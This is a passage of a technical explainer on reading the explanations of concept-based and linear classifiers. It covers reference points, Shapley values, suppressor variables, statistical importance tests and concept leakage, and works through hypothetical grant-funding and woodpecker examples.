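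One of the two models with the reversed pattern has no sigmoid function to keep its concept scores between 0 and 1, so an absent concept can have a negative score and a positive contribution. The missing sigmoid cannot fully explain the pattern, because a present concept with a positive score needs a negative weight to have negative relevance. Furby and colleagues leave the cause open. All four models classify between 75 and 79 per cent of birds correctly, so models with similar accuracy can have very different-looking explanations.

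### Recoding a concept

Suppose the funder replaces "vague aims" with "clear aims" and scores it as one minus the old score. To keep every total the same, the weight has to change from −2.5 to +2.5 and the constant from −2.0 to −4.5, because

$$-2.5c = 2.5(1-c) - 2.5$$

Applicant 1, who scored 0.8 for vagueness, now scores 0.2 for clarity. Her raw contribution for this concept changes from −2.0 to +0.5, although the classifier gives every proposal the same score as before. Her explanation now contains three positive raw contributions and one zero, yet the classifier still rejects her proposal. Everything that counted against her is in the constant, which doesn't correspond to any named concept.

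The centred contribution stays the same. Average clarity is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, so the contribution is 2.5 × (0.2 − 0.7) = −1.25, as it was for vagueness.

This holds for any linear recoding. If $\alpha c_i + \beta$ replaces the concept score $c_i$, the weight becomes $w_i/\alpha$ and the centred contribution is

$$\frac{w_i}{\alpha}\big((\alpha c_i+\beta)-(\alpha m_i+\beta)\big) = w_i(c_i-m_i)$$

whereas the raw contribution becomes $w_ic_i + w_i\beta/\alpha$. Raw contributions thus survive a change of units, where $\beta$ is 0, but not a change in where the scale begins. For many concepts, the beginning of the scale is a matter of convention. A CLIP similarity of 0 does not correspond to any recognisable amount of "pointy ears", and a designer could name most yes/no concepts the other way round.

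*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) presents an image classifier with no constants in its layers, so the contributions of its concepts add up exactly to each class score. Its weights vary from image to image. In one example, a concept for the colour yellow supplies 4.3 per cent of the score for "school bus". Assigning the whole score to concepts is an advantage, but the contributions are still measured from zero, and that choice of reference point is now part of the architecture.

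Percentages are risky in other models because, when some contributions are negative, a share can exceed 100 per cent or have the wrong sign. For example, Applicant 1's partner contributed +2.7 to a score of −0.9, a share of −300 per cent.

### Choosing whom to compare with

Centring does not specify which population to average over. Suppose funded proposals have average scores of 0.8 for the partner, 0.8 for the budget, 0.3 for a prior award and 0.1 for vague aims. Their average total is 2.2. Applicant 2's contributions then change as follows.

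| Applicant 2 | Against all proposals | Against funded proposals |
|---|---|---|
| named partner | −1.2 | −2.1 |
| detailed budget | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| prior award | −0.3 | −0.45 |
| vague aims | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| starting value | +0.25 | +2.2 |
| **Score** | **−0.4** | **−0.4** |

Her aims are clearer than the average proposal's but vaguer than the average funded proposal's, so they count in her favour in one column and against her in the other. Both columns are correct, but only the comparison with funded proposals would lead her to work on her aims.

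If an applicant wants to know why the funder rejected her, the reference point should be a proposal that the funder would have accepted. The average proposal only just qualifies, with a score of 0.25. If a stricter funder used a constant of −3.0, the average proposal would score −0.75, and an applicant who scored −0.2 would be above average but still rejected. Her centred contributions would add up to +0.55. They would correctly explain why she scored above average, but she asked why she was rejected.

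Comparing Applicant 2 with successful applicants, by contrast, overstates how far she is from being funded. Her contributions relative to the funded average add up to −2.6, but she is only 0.4 points short of the threshold. The other 2.2 points are the gap between the threshold and the average funded proposal, which she doesn't need to close to be funded.

In their 2010 definition, Štrumbelj and Kononenko count every possible feature value equally, however rare, because they want to be equally interested in each. They therefore don't need to choose a group of people. If the funder's four concepts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each averages 0.5, and the starting value happens to be 0. Applicant 1's contributions become +1.2, −0.6, −0.75 and −0.75. Her missing award now counts against her as much as her vague aims, though few applicants have an award. The advantage is that explanations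 don't change from year to year with the pool of applicants.

One might also object that the average proposal does not exist. If a prior award is a yes/no concept, nobody has the average score of 0.2. In *CLIP-QDA*, Kazmierczak, Berthier and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern when they plotted CLIP scores for "pointy-eared" over a set of pictures of cats and cars. The plot had two humps, one at low scores for cars and one at high scores for cats. The average score lies between the humps, and few pictures are likely to have it. They also applied SHAP to concept scores, so their explanations raise the same question of what to use as a baseline.

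For a linear score there is a good answer to this objection. With $N$ proposals, and $c_i^{(n)}$ for the score of proposal $n$ on concept $i$,

$$w_i(c_i-m_i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_i\big(c_i-c_i^{(n)}\big)$$

so the comparison with the average is also the average of the comparisons with every real proposal. Applicant 1 loses nothing on her missing award against the four fifths of applicants who lack one too, and 1.5 points against the remaining fifth, which averages to −0.3. No fictional applicant with a fifth of an award is necessary.

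### Explaining one class against another

Even centred contributions can be misleading when a classifier has many classes. As in the three-way film review classifier, adding the same vector $a$ to the weights of every class does not change any probability, but it changes the raw contribution of concept $i$ to each class by $a_ic_i$ and its centred contribution by $a_i(c_i-m_i)$.

For instance, take a hypothetical bird classifier and a photograph in which "red head" has a score of 1.

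| Weight of "red head" for | Original | After subtracting 3 |
|---|---|---|
| red-headed woodpecker | +2.0 | −1.0 |
| pileated woodpecker | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| Carolina wren | −0.5 | −3.5 |

In the original version, a red head contributes +2.0 to the score for the red-headed woodpecker. After the subtraction it contributes −1.0, as if it were evidence against the species. Training with a penalty on large weights usually selects one of these equivalent versions because its weights are small, not because it fits the data better.

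In both versions, though, a red head favours the red-headed woodpecker over the pileated by 0.5 and over the wren by 2.5. To explain why the model chose class $k$ over class $l$, one therefore uses

$$\ln\frac{P(k)}{P(l)} = s_k - s_l = \sum_i (w_{ki}-w_{li})\,c_i + b_k - b_l$$

and reads each term of the sum as a concept's contribution to this choice. A reference point is still necessary, since recoding a concept would move these terms just as it moves any other raw contribution. With one, each term becomes $(w_{ki}-w_{li})(c_i-r_i)$.

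Subtracting one class's contributions from another's is especially useful when the classes are similar. In the ImageNet model of Oikarinen and colleagues, "citrus fruit" has a large weight for both "orange" and "lemon", while orange colours count towards "orange" and yellow colours towards "lemon". Citrus fruit may well have one of the longest bars in a chart for "orange" alone, but most of its contribution would cancel out in a comparison with "lemon".

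Oikarinen and colleagues compare two classes when they correct their model, which had labelled a picture of a hamper as a shopping basket. "A basket" was among the concepts with the highest scores, but it describes both objects. They chose "made of rope or string" instead, because hampers are more often woven, and raised its weight for "hamper" while lowering it by the same amount for "shopping basket". Lundberg and Lee also compare two classes in an experiment with handwritten digits. They use each explanation method to select the pixels that make a network classify an image as an 8 instead of a 3, erase 20 per cent of the pixels, and measure how far the log odds move towards 3.

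The logarithm of the odds has long been used to measure evidence. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, build their explanations on the weight of evidence, a quantity from information theory that measures how strongly a fact favours one hypothesis over another. They base their design principles on research into how people explain things to each other, and adapt the method to problems with many classes. Users of these explanations have to specify which alternative they are comparing a class against, which they can forget to do when they read a list of contributions to a single class.

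### Scores and probabilities

Contributions add up in the score but not in the probability. Suppose the funder's classifier is a logistic regression. If we learn about Applicant 1's partner first, the probability rises from 0.56, the value for the average proposal, to 0.81, a gain of 25 percentage points. If we learn about the partner last, it rises from 0.11 to 0.29, a gain of only 18 points.

A Shapley value for the probability has to average over the orders in which concepts are added, and it no longer equals $w_i(c_i-m_i)$. The choice between score and probability matters for Štrumbelj and Kononenko's definition, which applies to classifiers with outputs between 0 and 1. Two people could therefore report different "Shapley values" for the same logistic regression because one explained the score and the other the probability.

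Each contribution to the score multiplies the odds of acceptance by a fixed factor, whatever the starting score. A contribution of 1.2 multiplies them by $e^{1.2}$, or about 3.3. Applicant 1's budget multiplies them by 0.45, her lack of an award by 0.74 and her vague aims by 0.29. Multiplying the average proposal's odds of 1.28 to 1 by all four factors gives her odds of 0.41 to 1, or a probability of 0.29.

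Štrumbelj and Kononenko's opening example uses the passenger list of the *Titanic*. A Naive Bayes classifier, whose prediction becomes a sum when one takes logarithms, gives an adult woman travelling third class a 67 per cent chance of survival, against 32 per cent for passengers in general. Being female raises her predicted chance, while being an adult and travelling third class lower it. In log odds, the prediction rises from −0.75 to 0.71, so the three contributions add up to about 1.46, and being female must contribute more than this because the other two are negative. In percentage points, dividing the 35-point rise among the three facts also requires choosing an order in which to add them or averaging over all orders.

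### Which comparison for which question?

Checking the funder's arithmetic requires the raw contributions and the constant, since these are the numbers the classifier adds up. Raw contributions also work well when zero has a clear meaning. If the funder announces that a partner is worth up to 3 points, telling Applicant 1 that she received 2.7 of them is informative without comparing her to other applicants. In a word-based classifier, zero means that the word does not occur. The case for raw contributions is weak when the zero point is an arbitrary result of how a model computes similarity, or when a concept could just as well be named for its opposite.

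Comparing an input with the average over all inputs shows what is unusual about it. An applicant who wonders why others were funded and she was not should see her proposal compared with the funded ones or, better, with those just above the threshold. She can also compare her proposal with a single competitor's. Compared with Applicant 2, Applicant 1 gains 2.4 points from her partner but loses 1.4 on her budget and 1.5 on her vague aims, so she ends up 0.5 points behind.

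Training can also give the reference point a meaning. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe Steerling-8B, a language model whose score for each possible word splits exactly into contributions from a concept layer. To explain a prediction in terms of the words in the prompt, they need to know what the model would do without a given word. They train it on texts with words masked out, so it learns a representation of "no information at this position" and the comparison uses a kind of input the model has seen in training.

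This solves a problem for deep networks, which may behave erratically on an unfamiliar reference point. Linear classifiers don't have this problem because their scores follow the same formula everywhere. The reference point for the funder's classifier therefore only needs to give a comparison that is meaningful to the person who receives it. A mask would not ensure that, because "no information about the budget" could mean an average budget or no budget at all.

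Whoever draws the chart usually chooses the reference point and may have an interest in the result. If the funder compares rejected applicants only with its best proposals, almost every concept will show a shortfall and the case for rejection will look overwhelming. If it reports raw contributions after renaming its negative concepts, the chart will have no negative bars. An applicant can detect either choice only if the chart shows the starting value and whose score that is.

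## What happens to the explanation when concepts are correlated?

Suppose the funder adds a fifth concept, "letter of support", and every named partner writes a letter, so the two concepts always have the same score. Training can divide the partner's weight of 3.0 between them in any way. A proposal gets the same total score whether the weights are 3 and 0, 1.5 and 1.5, or 5 and −2, because only their sum matters. The explanations differ, though. Applicant 1 scores 0.9 on both concepts, against an average of 0.5.

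| Weights for partner and letter | Centred contributions for Applicant 1 | Sum of squared weights | Sum of absolute weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 0 | +1.2 and 0 | 9 | 3 |
| 1.5 and 1.5 | +0.6 and +0.6 | 4.5 | 3 |
| 5 and −2 | +2.0 and −0.8 | 29 | 7 |

Depending on the split, her letter had no effect, helped her as much as her partner did, or counted against her. Each row correctly describes one classifier, but the funder couldn't tell which classifier is better from the proposals it has received.

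### How training chooses between equivalent weights

The penalty on large weights usually determines which pair of weights is chosen. A ridge penalty adds up the squared weights, so it is smallest at 1.5 and 1.5. A lasso penalty adds up the absolute weights, which rules out 5 and −2 but gives the same total for 3 and 0, 1.5 and 1.5, and 0 and 3. Real concept scores are rarely exact duplicates. With near-duplicates, the lasso tends to keep whichever concept fits the training examples slightly better and drop the other, so a few new examples can reverse the choice.

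The equal split under ridge is not evidence that the two concepts matter equally. If the funder scored letters from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, ridge would give weights of 0.6 and 1.2, and the letter would account for 80 per cent of what the pair adds to the score. Standardising the concepts first prevents this, but then the penalty alone produces the equal split.

Without a penalty on the weights, nearly duplicate concepts make the weights unstable. In ordinary least-squares regression with two concepts, a correlation of $r$ multiplies the standard error of each weight by $1/\sqrt{1-r^2}$, which is 2.3 for a correlation of 0.9 and 7.1 for 0.99.

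Oikarinen and colleagues delete near-duplicate phrases before training their label-free model, which removes the obvious correlations. But concepts with quite different names can also be correlated. In the animal photographs that Teneggi and Sulam use, for example, the attributes of a tiger include "meat", "meat teeth", "hunter" and "stalker".

The joint contribution of duplicate concepts does not depend on how the weight is split between them. Applicant 1's partner and letter together add 1.2 in every row of the table, so the funder could safely report that number for the pair.

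The split does matter for applicants who don't fit the pattern. Suppose that next year, for the first time, someone applies with a letter but no partner. She scores 0.5 for the letter and otherwise matches Applicant 2. Her total is −0.7 with the first pair of weights, 0.05 with the second and −1.7 with the third. The funder would accept her only if it had trained with a ridge penalty.

### Suppressors

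Correlation can also give a large weight to a concept that has nothing to do with the class. Take a hypothetical classifier that looks for red-headed woodpeckers. Evening light makes every bird look redder, so the concept score for "red head" mixes the true redness of the head, $z$, with the warmth of the light, $d$. A second concept, "warm light", measures the light alone:

$$x_1 = z + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

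Suppose that $z$ and $d$ are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Woodpeckers therefore appear in warm light as often as other birds do. The best guess for the true redness from "red head" alone is $x_1/2$, which leaves half of the variance in true redness unexplained. But with weights of 1 and −1, the light cancels out and the score is $x_1 - x_2 = z$.

In a photograph with $z = 1$ and $d = 2$, the concept scores are 3 and 2, and the contributions are +3 and −2. Both averages are 0, so raw and centred contributions are the same. A reader of the chart would probably conclude that warm light is evidence against a woodpecker, although it isn't evidence for or against one.

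An input like "warm light" is unrelated to the class but gets a non-zero weight because it cancels noise in another input. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. A disease may depend on blood pressure but not on age. Since normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model may still use age to correct the blood pressure reading.

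A suppressor's weight can exceed that of the concept it corrects. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023; XAI stands for explainable AI) gives an example in which the suppressor's weight is just over twice as large. This result depends partly on the inputs' units. Standardising both inputs gives weights of 0.62 for the informative input and 0.35 for the suppressor. That restores the right order, but would still mislead someone who expects an irrelevant input to have no importance.

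### Correcting the weights with covariances

In 2014 Stefan Haufe and colleagues proposed a correction for linear models. The weights describe how to compute the score from the concepts. The correction describes the reverse, how each concept tends to change when the score rises by one point:

$$a_i = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(c_i, s)}{\mathrm{Var}(s)}$$

They call the resulting list of numbers the pattern. To calculate it, one multiplies the weights by the covariance matrix of the concepts and divides by the variance of the score. In the woodpecker example the score has variance 1, so

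$$\begin{pmatrix}2 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\ -1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\ 0\end{pmatrix}$$

and "warm light" gets exactly zero.

The pattern also solves the problem of duplicates. Partner and letter have the same covariance with the score, so they get the same value however training divided the weight between them. But the letter gets this value even when its weight is 0 and the classifier never uses it.

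The zero for "warm light" depends on how well the classifier removes the light. Penalties on large weights make the removal less complete. If one predicts $z$ by least squares with a ridge penalty of strength 1, the weights shrink to 0.4 and −0.2, and the score becomes $0.4z + 0.2d$. The score now contains some of the light, and its covariance is 0.6 with "red head" and 0.2 with "warm light". The pattern correctly shows that this classifier's score rises in warm light, but it no longer separates inputs that are related to the class from those that are not.

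The pattern, like the weights, is the same for every input, which is the greater difficulty for explaining single predictions. Multiplying each weight by its pattern value and by the score gives contributions, $w_ia_is$, that add up to the score. For the woodpecker photograph, they are +1 and 0. However, the contributions have the same proportions for every input, so two applicants with equal scores would receive identical explanations, even if one had a strong partner and no budget and the other had the reverse.

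*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) adapts the pattern to single predictions. Its method, PatternLocal, first fits a linear model to a complicated classifier's behaviour near one input. It then computes the covariance of each feature with the linear model's output across the training examples near that input, counting closer examples more heavily.

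The PatternLocal toy problem has three features, $z_1 + d$, $z_2 - d$ and $d$, and the class depends on whether $z_1$ and $z_2$ have the same sign. The third feature is a suppressor. Its weight in the local linear model varies between inputs but is generally not zero, whereas PatternLocal assigns it almost zero importance.

For a classifier that is already linear, the method adds little. The local linear model is the classifier itself, so only the choice of nearby examples can make a difference. In the woodpecker example, let examples at distance $\delta$ from the photograph count in proportion to $e^{-k\delta^2/2}$, so a larger $k$ means a narrower neighbourhood. The local covariances of the two concepts with the score are then in the ratio

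$$1+k \; : \; -k$$

A very wide neighbourhood gives the pattern, 1 and 0, while a very narrow one gives the weights, 1 and −1, because "red head" and "warm light" are hardly correlated within a small region. Gjølbye and colleagues derive an exact zero for their toy problem from the covariances of the whole dataset, which differ from those in a narrow neighbourhood. In the woodpecker example, the ratio is also the same for every photograph, so it gives no information about any particular one.

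One test of PatternLocal used 40,000 artificial images in which the class depends on small block shapes hidden in noise. Half of the scenarios used smoothed noise, which turns background pixels near the shapes into suppressors. When the task was not linear, PatternLocal assigned importance to the correct pixels more accurately than other explanation methods. But when the shapes could also move and rotate in smoothed noise, two simple edge-detection filters did as well or better. These filters don't use the classifier, so a high score on this test doesn't prove that a method explains a classifier. On brain scans with artificial lesions and few sharp edges, the filters failed in the examples shown. Every method was also tuned using the known correct pixels, which nobody has for a real classifier.

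### Shapley values for correlated concepts

The centred contribution is the Shapley value if we assume that the unknown concepts vary independently of the known ones. If the known scores help predict the unknown ones, the calculation changes. Before anyone looks at the woodpecker photograph, the expected score is 0.

- If one learns first that "red head" is 3, one expects half of this to be light, so the expected score rises to 1.5. Learning that "warm light" is 2 then lowers it to 1.
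- If one learns first that "warm light" is 2, the expected score stays at 0, since light is unrelated to the true redness. Learning that "red head" is 3 then raises it to 1.

"Red head" adds 1.5 in one order and 1 in the other, and "warm light" adds −0.5 and 0. The averages, 1.25 and −0.25, are the Shapley values. Light counts for much less here than in the contributions of +3 and −2, but its value isn't zero, because adding "warm light" after "red head" corrects the estimate made from "red head" alone.

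For duplicates, the calculation divides the joint contribution equally. Learning about either the partner or the letter reveals the other, so whichever comes first adds 1.2 and the second adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders, each gets +0.6, whatever their weights are. If the letter has a weight of 0, Applicant 1 is still told that it raised her score by 0.6, even though the funder could remove it from the sum without changing the score.

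### Which methods give a suppressor credit?

For the woodpecker photograph, common explanation methods give the following values.

| Method | What it measures | Red head | Warm light |
|---|---|---|---|
| weight | change in score per unit of the concept | 1 | −1 |
| SHAP, assuming independence | centred contribution | 3 | −2 |
| SHAP, using the correlation | average change in expected score | 1.25 | −0.25 |
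| partial dependence | average score with the concept fixed and the other free to vary independently | 3 | −2 |
| permutation importance | squared error added by shuffling the concept among photographs | 4 | 2 |
| pixel flipping | squared error added by setting the weight to 0 | 2 | 1 |
| marginal plot | average score of photographs with the same concept score | 1.5 | 0 |
| FIRM | standard deviation of the marginal plot | 0.71 | 0 |
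| pattern | covariance with the score | 1 | 0 |

Wilming and colleagues prove that the methods divide in the same way for a two-class problem. The first feature is the class, coded as 1 or −1, plus noise, and the second is noise alone. Whenever the noise in the two features is correlated, the best possible classifier gives the second feature a non-zero weight, and the first six methods in the table give it some importance.

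They show the same for three more methods. LIME explains a prediction by fitting a linear model to the outputs for altered copies of the input. For a linear classifier, this roughly reproduces the weights. Integrated gradients averages the gradient between a reference point and the input, which gives the weight times the distance from the reference point. Counterfactual explanations look for a nearby input with a different decision. For the woodpecker photograph with a threshold of 0, reaching the nearest point on the boundary requires lowering "red head" by 0.5 and raising "warm light" by 0.5.

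Wilming and colleagues say the zeros in the last three rows arise because these methods use the training data's statistics, including its correlations. That can't be the whole reason, since SHAP with the correlation also uses these statistics and still gives "warm light" −0.25. The three methods all relate each concept to the score separately, and "warm light" by itself is unrelated to the score. It matters only once "red head" is known, and any method that considers the two together will find this.

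Two other results from the same paper support this reading. Shapley values can divide the variance a model explains among its concepts. If we train a new model for each set of concepts, "red head" alone explains 0.5 of the variance in the true redness, "warm light" alone explains none, and together they explain all of it. "Red head" then gets 0.75 and "warm light" 0.25. If we instead keep the full model and multiply each concept's weight by its covariance with the target, "red head" gets everything. The first calculation gives a share to "warm light" because adding it improves the predictions.

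The pixel-flipping row matters in practice because researchers often test an explanation's faithfulness by removing the inputs it marks as important and measuring how much worse the model performs. Removing "warm light" makes the predictions worse, so an explanation that correctly shows no link between light and woodpeckers gets a lower score.

### Should an explanation mention the suppressor?

Haufe and colleagues argue that a useful method should give importance only to inputs statistically associated with the class. They say that explanations without this property can't serve the purposes people have for them. A radiologist who sees importance on healthy tissue may reject a good model. A scientist looking for causes of a disease may follow up a variable unrelated to the disease. Someone checking for discrimination may find high importance on gender when the model uses gender only to remove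 gender-related variation from other inputs.

They also question whether a model "uses" a suppressor. Changing the actual light has no effect on this classifier's score. If the photographer had waited for neutral light, "warm light" would have scored 0 instead of 2 and "red head" 1 instead of 3, so the total would still be 1.

"Warm light" does affect the score. If "red head" stays at 3, the score changes by one point for each point of change in "warm light". Wilming and colleagues warn that a counterfactual explanation might lead someone to infer, wrongly, that the suppressor has a causal influence on the classifier's decision. They are right that the suppressor and the score are uncorrelated, but the suppressor does influence the score in the classifier's arithmetic.

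The choice of explanation matters when a concept score is wrong. Suppose the light is neutral and the true redness is 1, so "red head" scores 1, but the light detector mistakenly reports 2. "Red head" contributes +1 and "warm light" contributes −2, so the total is −1 and the classifier misses the woodpecker. A reader can use these contributions to trace the miss to the light detector, whereas an explanation that always gives "warm light" zero would hide the detector's error.

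A similar disagreement concerns concepts that the classifier doesn't use. Wilming and colleagues cite Janzing, Minorics and Bloebaum (2020), who defend the version of SHAP that assumes independence and consider the version that uses observed correlations flawed. The letter of support gives one reason to agree, because its weight is 0 and giving it +0.6 misstates its contribution to the funder's sum. But if the concept were the applicant's age, the +0.6 would be a useful sign that something in the sum is correlated with age. It would be wrong only if it were presented as the effect of age on the score.

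So an applicant who wants to check or contest her result needs the contributions, including those of suppressors, while a reader who wants to learn which features distinguish woodpeckers from other birds needs the pattern. The chart with +3 and −2 shows the contributions accurately but misleads a reader who takes it for the pattern. A caption such as "red head: 3, of which 2 is due to the light" would help with two concepts, but nobody could write such captions for a hundred correlated concepts that each correct several others.

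Requiring statistical association also has a weakness. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that few real suppressors are perfectly unrelated to the class, and that it is then unclear how much importance a suppressor should have. If woodpeckers were slightly more common in the evening, "warm light" would be associated with them, and a contribution of −2 would satisfy the rule. The rule forbids importance for unrelated inputs but doesn't limit the size or sign of the importance given to a barely related input.

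### Three kinds of importance

Teneggi and Sulam distinguish three definitions of importance. They express each as a claim that a concept is unimportant, which can be tested on data.

- A concept is globally unimportant if its score and the model's output are independent over the whole population.
- It is unimportant given the others if the two are independent once all the other concept scores are known.
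- It is locally unimportant for one input, relative to a chosen set $S$ of other concepts, if the output has the same distribution whether one fixes only the concepts in $S$ at their observed values or fixes this concept as well.

Suppressors and duplicates turn out to be opposites.

| Does the concept matter? | Warm light | Letter of support |
|---|---|---|
| over the population, on its own | no | yes |
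| given all the other concepts | yes | no |

The entries in the letter's row hold for all three ways of dividing the weight. Even when the weights are 5 and −2, knowing the letter's score adds nothing once the partner's score is known.

The local definition depends on $S$. For the woodpecker photograph, knowing only that "warm light" is 2 leaves the distribution of the score unchanged, with mean 0 and variance 1. If "red head" is already known to be 3, the score has mean 1.5 and variance 0.5, and adding "warm light" fixes it at 1. "Warm light" is therefore locally unimportant if $S$ is empty but important if $S$ contains "red head". The Shapley value that uses the correlation averages the same comparisons, but includes only the change in the mean.

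Teneggi and Sulam also prove a result about models that act on an image's vector rather than on named concepts. If a linear classifier is independent of a concept, its weight vector need not be at right angles to the concept's direction, and the converse also fails. The two running examples show this if the concept scores are treated as the vector. The woodpecker classifier's score is independent of the light, although its weights of 1 and −1 are not at right angles to "warm light". The funder's classifier has weights of 3 and 0, which puts it at right angles to "letter of support", but its score still varies with the letter.

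### Testing by betting

To test a concept, Teneggi and Sulam have a computer bet against the claim that it is unimportant. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and in each round stakes a fraction $v_t$ of it. The payoff $\kappa_t$ lies between −1 and 1, and the wealth becomes

$$K_t = K_{t-1}(1 + v_t\kappa_t)$$

If the concept is unimportant, the payoffs average zero, so the probability that the bettor's wealth ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the test stops when the wealth reaches 20, which is good evidence that the concept matters.

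The payoff comes from comparing real data with altered data. The test for global importance swaps the concept scores of two images but leaves the model's outputs in place. If concept and output are independent, the swapped pairs have the same distribution as the real ones. The test for importance given the other concepts replaces the concept score with a random value that would be plausible for an image with the same other scores. The test for local importance compares the model's outputs for images that match the concepts in $S$ with its outputs for images that also match the tested concept. In all three tests, the bettor uses the earlier rounds to learn a function that tells the two kinds of data apart, and wins when the function can do so on new data.

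The bettor wins sooner when the dependence is stronger, so concepts can be ranked by the number of rounds needed. The ranking shows how easily a dependence can be detected in the data, but not whether a concept raises or lowers the output or by how many points. Testing many concepts also requires a stricter threshold. With 20 concepts, the bettor's wealth must reach 400 instead of 20 for the first concept, 200 for the second, and so on. This limits the expected share of findings that are false to 5 per cent.

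Teneggi and Sulam applied the tests to eight CLIP-like models, which classify an image by comparing its vector with that of a phrase such as "a photo of a tiger". For comparison, they also trained post-hoc concept bottleneck models and ranked concepts by their average absolute weight.

The test of global importance used AwA2, a set of 37,322 photographs of 50 animal species. For each of the ten species that the models recognised best, it covered ten attributes that the species has and ten that it lacks. One measure was how many of the top ten attributes in each importance ranking were ones the species has. The other was how well the rankings from different models agreed, on a scale from −1 to 1.

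| Ranking by | Share of top ten that the species has | Agreement between models |
|---|---|---|
| global test | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| test given the other concepts | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| linear weights | 0.53 | 0.36 |

A random ranking would reach 0.5 in the first column, so the weights do barely better than chance, and the test given the other concepts does only slightly better. Some of this is expected, because attributes such as "meat", "hunter" and "stalker" carry much the same information and each adds little once the others are known. As in Aysel and colleagues' test, a low share may also mean that the classifier uses a concept's absence as evidence.

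The test of local importance used CUB, the collection of bird photographs behind the 200-species models. Each image had seven concepts that were present and typical of its species and seven random ones that were absent. The test separated the two groups well, with an F1 score (which combines missed concepts and false alarms) of 0.93 when $S$ contained one other concept and 0.88 when it contained four. The choice of concepts made this easier, because a typical feature of the species narrows down the bird considerably, while one more absent concept adds little information when most birds lack most of the 312 concepts. Human annotators also supplied the concept scores, which removed a source of error that a working system would have.

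For Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet with ten easily separated classes, the models had to supply the concept scores themselves. Agreement between models on the local rankings fell to 0.59, from 0.81 on the birds. The local test did identify important concepts that the global tests missed. For example, "fishing" mattered for a photograph of an English springer in water, though it may not matter for the breed in general. Concepts with the smallest linear weights also did not always rank last in importance for individual images.

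Tests that condition on other concepts depend on how well the random values they substitute follow the correlations between concepts. Teneggi and Sulam estimate plausible values from images with similar concept scores, and they set each estimate to use the equivalent of 2,000 images, about a fifth of Imagenette's 9,469 training images. If the substituted values follow the correlations too loosely, the altered data will differ from the real data even for a concept that adds nothing. The test could then declare a near-duplicate of another concept important, which conditioning is meant to prevent.

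## Do the concept scores measure what their names say?

Young red-headed woodpeckers have brown heads. Suppose a bird classifier scores a photograph of a young one 0.9 for "red head" because its first model raises that score whenever it detects the species' white wing patches. With a weight of 2.0, "red head" contributes +1.8. This number is correct, since the total would be 1.8 points lower if the concept score were 0. But a reader of the chart could wrongly conclude that the model recognised the bird by a red head.

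Choosing a better reference point or allowing for correlated concepts doesn't correct the mistake, because the final classifier receives only the 0.9. One has to examine the first model, which turns the photograph into concept scores and is usually an ordinary neural network.

### Leakage

Pileated woodpeckers also have red on their heads, so annotators would mark "red head" as present in both species, and that concept alone doesn't distinguish them. But the first model outputs a number between 0 and 1, which may be slightly higher for one species than the other.

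| | Red-headed woodpecker | Pileated woodpecker |
|---|---|---|
| annotators' label for "red head" | 1 | 1 |
| concept score | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| score with weight 100 and constant −90 | +5 | −5 |
| the same score after rounding the concept score | +10 | +10 |

A classifier trained on the continuous concept scores can use this difference, which is leakage because it carries extra information about the species. The classifier gives the first bird a 0.993 probability of being a red-headed woodpecker and the second a 0.007 probability. If the average concept score is 0.9, the centred contributions are +5 and −5, and a chart in the style of the label-free model would show a "NOT red head" bar for the pileated woodpecker.

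A penalty on large weights would rule out a weight of 100, but weights of 1 can produce the same gap of 10 points if a hundred concepts each differ by 0.1 between the two species.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces leakage to the training objective, which rewards a concept score for encoding its concept but doesn't penalise it for encoding anything else. A single score could even encode the whole image and still satisfy the objective.

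One test measured how much the concept scores reveal about properties that are not among the concepts, beyond what the true concepts reveal. In MPI3D, a dataset of images that vary in a few known factors, the task was to name an object's shape. The object's horizontal position was relevant to the task but was not a concept. The concept scores removed 28.1 per cent of the uncertainty about it, compared with 35.0 per cent for an ordinary network's internal activations. They also removed 7.4 per cent of the uncertainty about the vertical position, which was irrelevant to the task. On the CUB bird photographs, the figure was 3.8 per cent for both the concept bottleneck model and the ordinary network.

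### Random words as concepts

If a classifier depends on what its concept names mean, replacing them with random words should make it less accurate. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, tested this on CUB with phrases of one to five words drawn at random from the English vocabulary. The classifier was as accurate with 512 random phrases as with 512 bird attributes written by GPT-3, but when the number was cut to 64, the random phrases did much worse.

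Linear algebra explains why the number of concepts matters. Let $a$ be the $n$ activations of an image network, and suppose the first model computes $K$ concept scores as weighted sums of them, $c = Ga$. If $K$ is at least $n$ and the sums are different enough from one another, some matrix $H$ undoes the step, so that $a = Hc$. Any class score that an ordinary network computes from its activations as $v^\top a$ is then also a weighted sum of the concept scores:

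$$v^\top a = (H^\top v)^\top c$$

The final classifier can therefore copy the ordinary network whatever the concepts are called. De Santis and colleagues report that Srivastava and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with an untrained concept layer, and that other studies found the effect with about half as many concepts as activations.

The way people collect concept labels can produce the same result with far fewer concepts. VLG-CBM, a model by Srivastava and colleagues, assigns each concept to particular classes and looks for it only in images of those classes. De Santis and colleagues replaced its concepts for CUB with phrases such as "bird pizza". The model stayed about as accurate as an ordinary network while using only one or two concepts per prediction. Since "bird pizza" could only receive a positive label on images of its assigned species, learning the concept was nearly the same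 as learning the species. When De Santis and colleagues labelled every concept across all images, accuracy fell substantially for both real and random concepts.

High accuracy is not evidence that a model's concept scores match their names, because random words can also produce high accuracy. The scores may still match when the names are sensible. Yan and colleagues also found that 32 well-chosen attributes were enough for similar accuracy on CUB. With so few concepts, random phrases would no longer be enough.

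### Evidence from the wrong part of the picture

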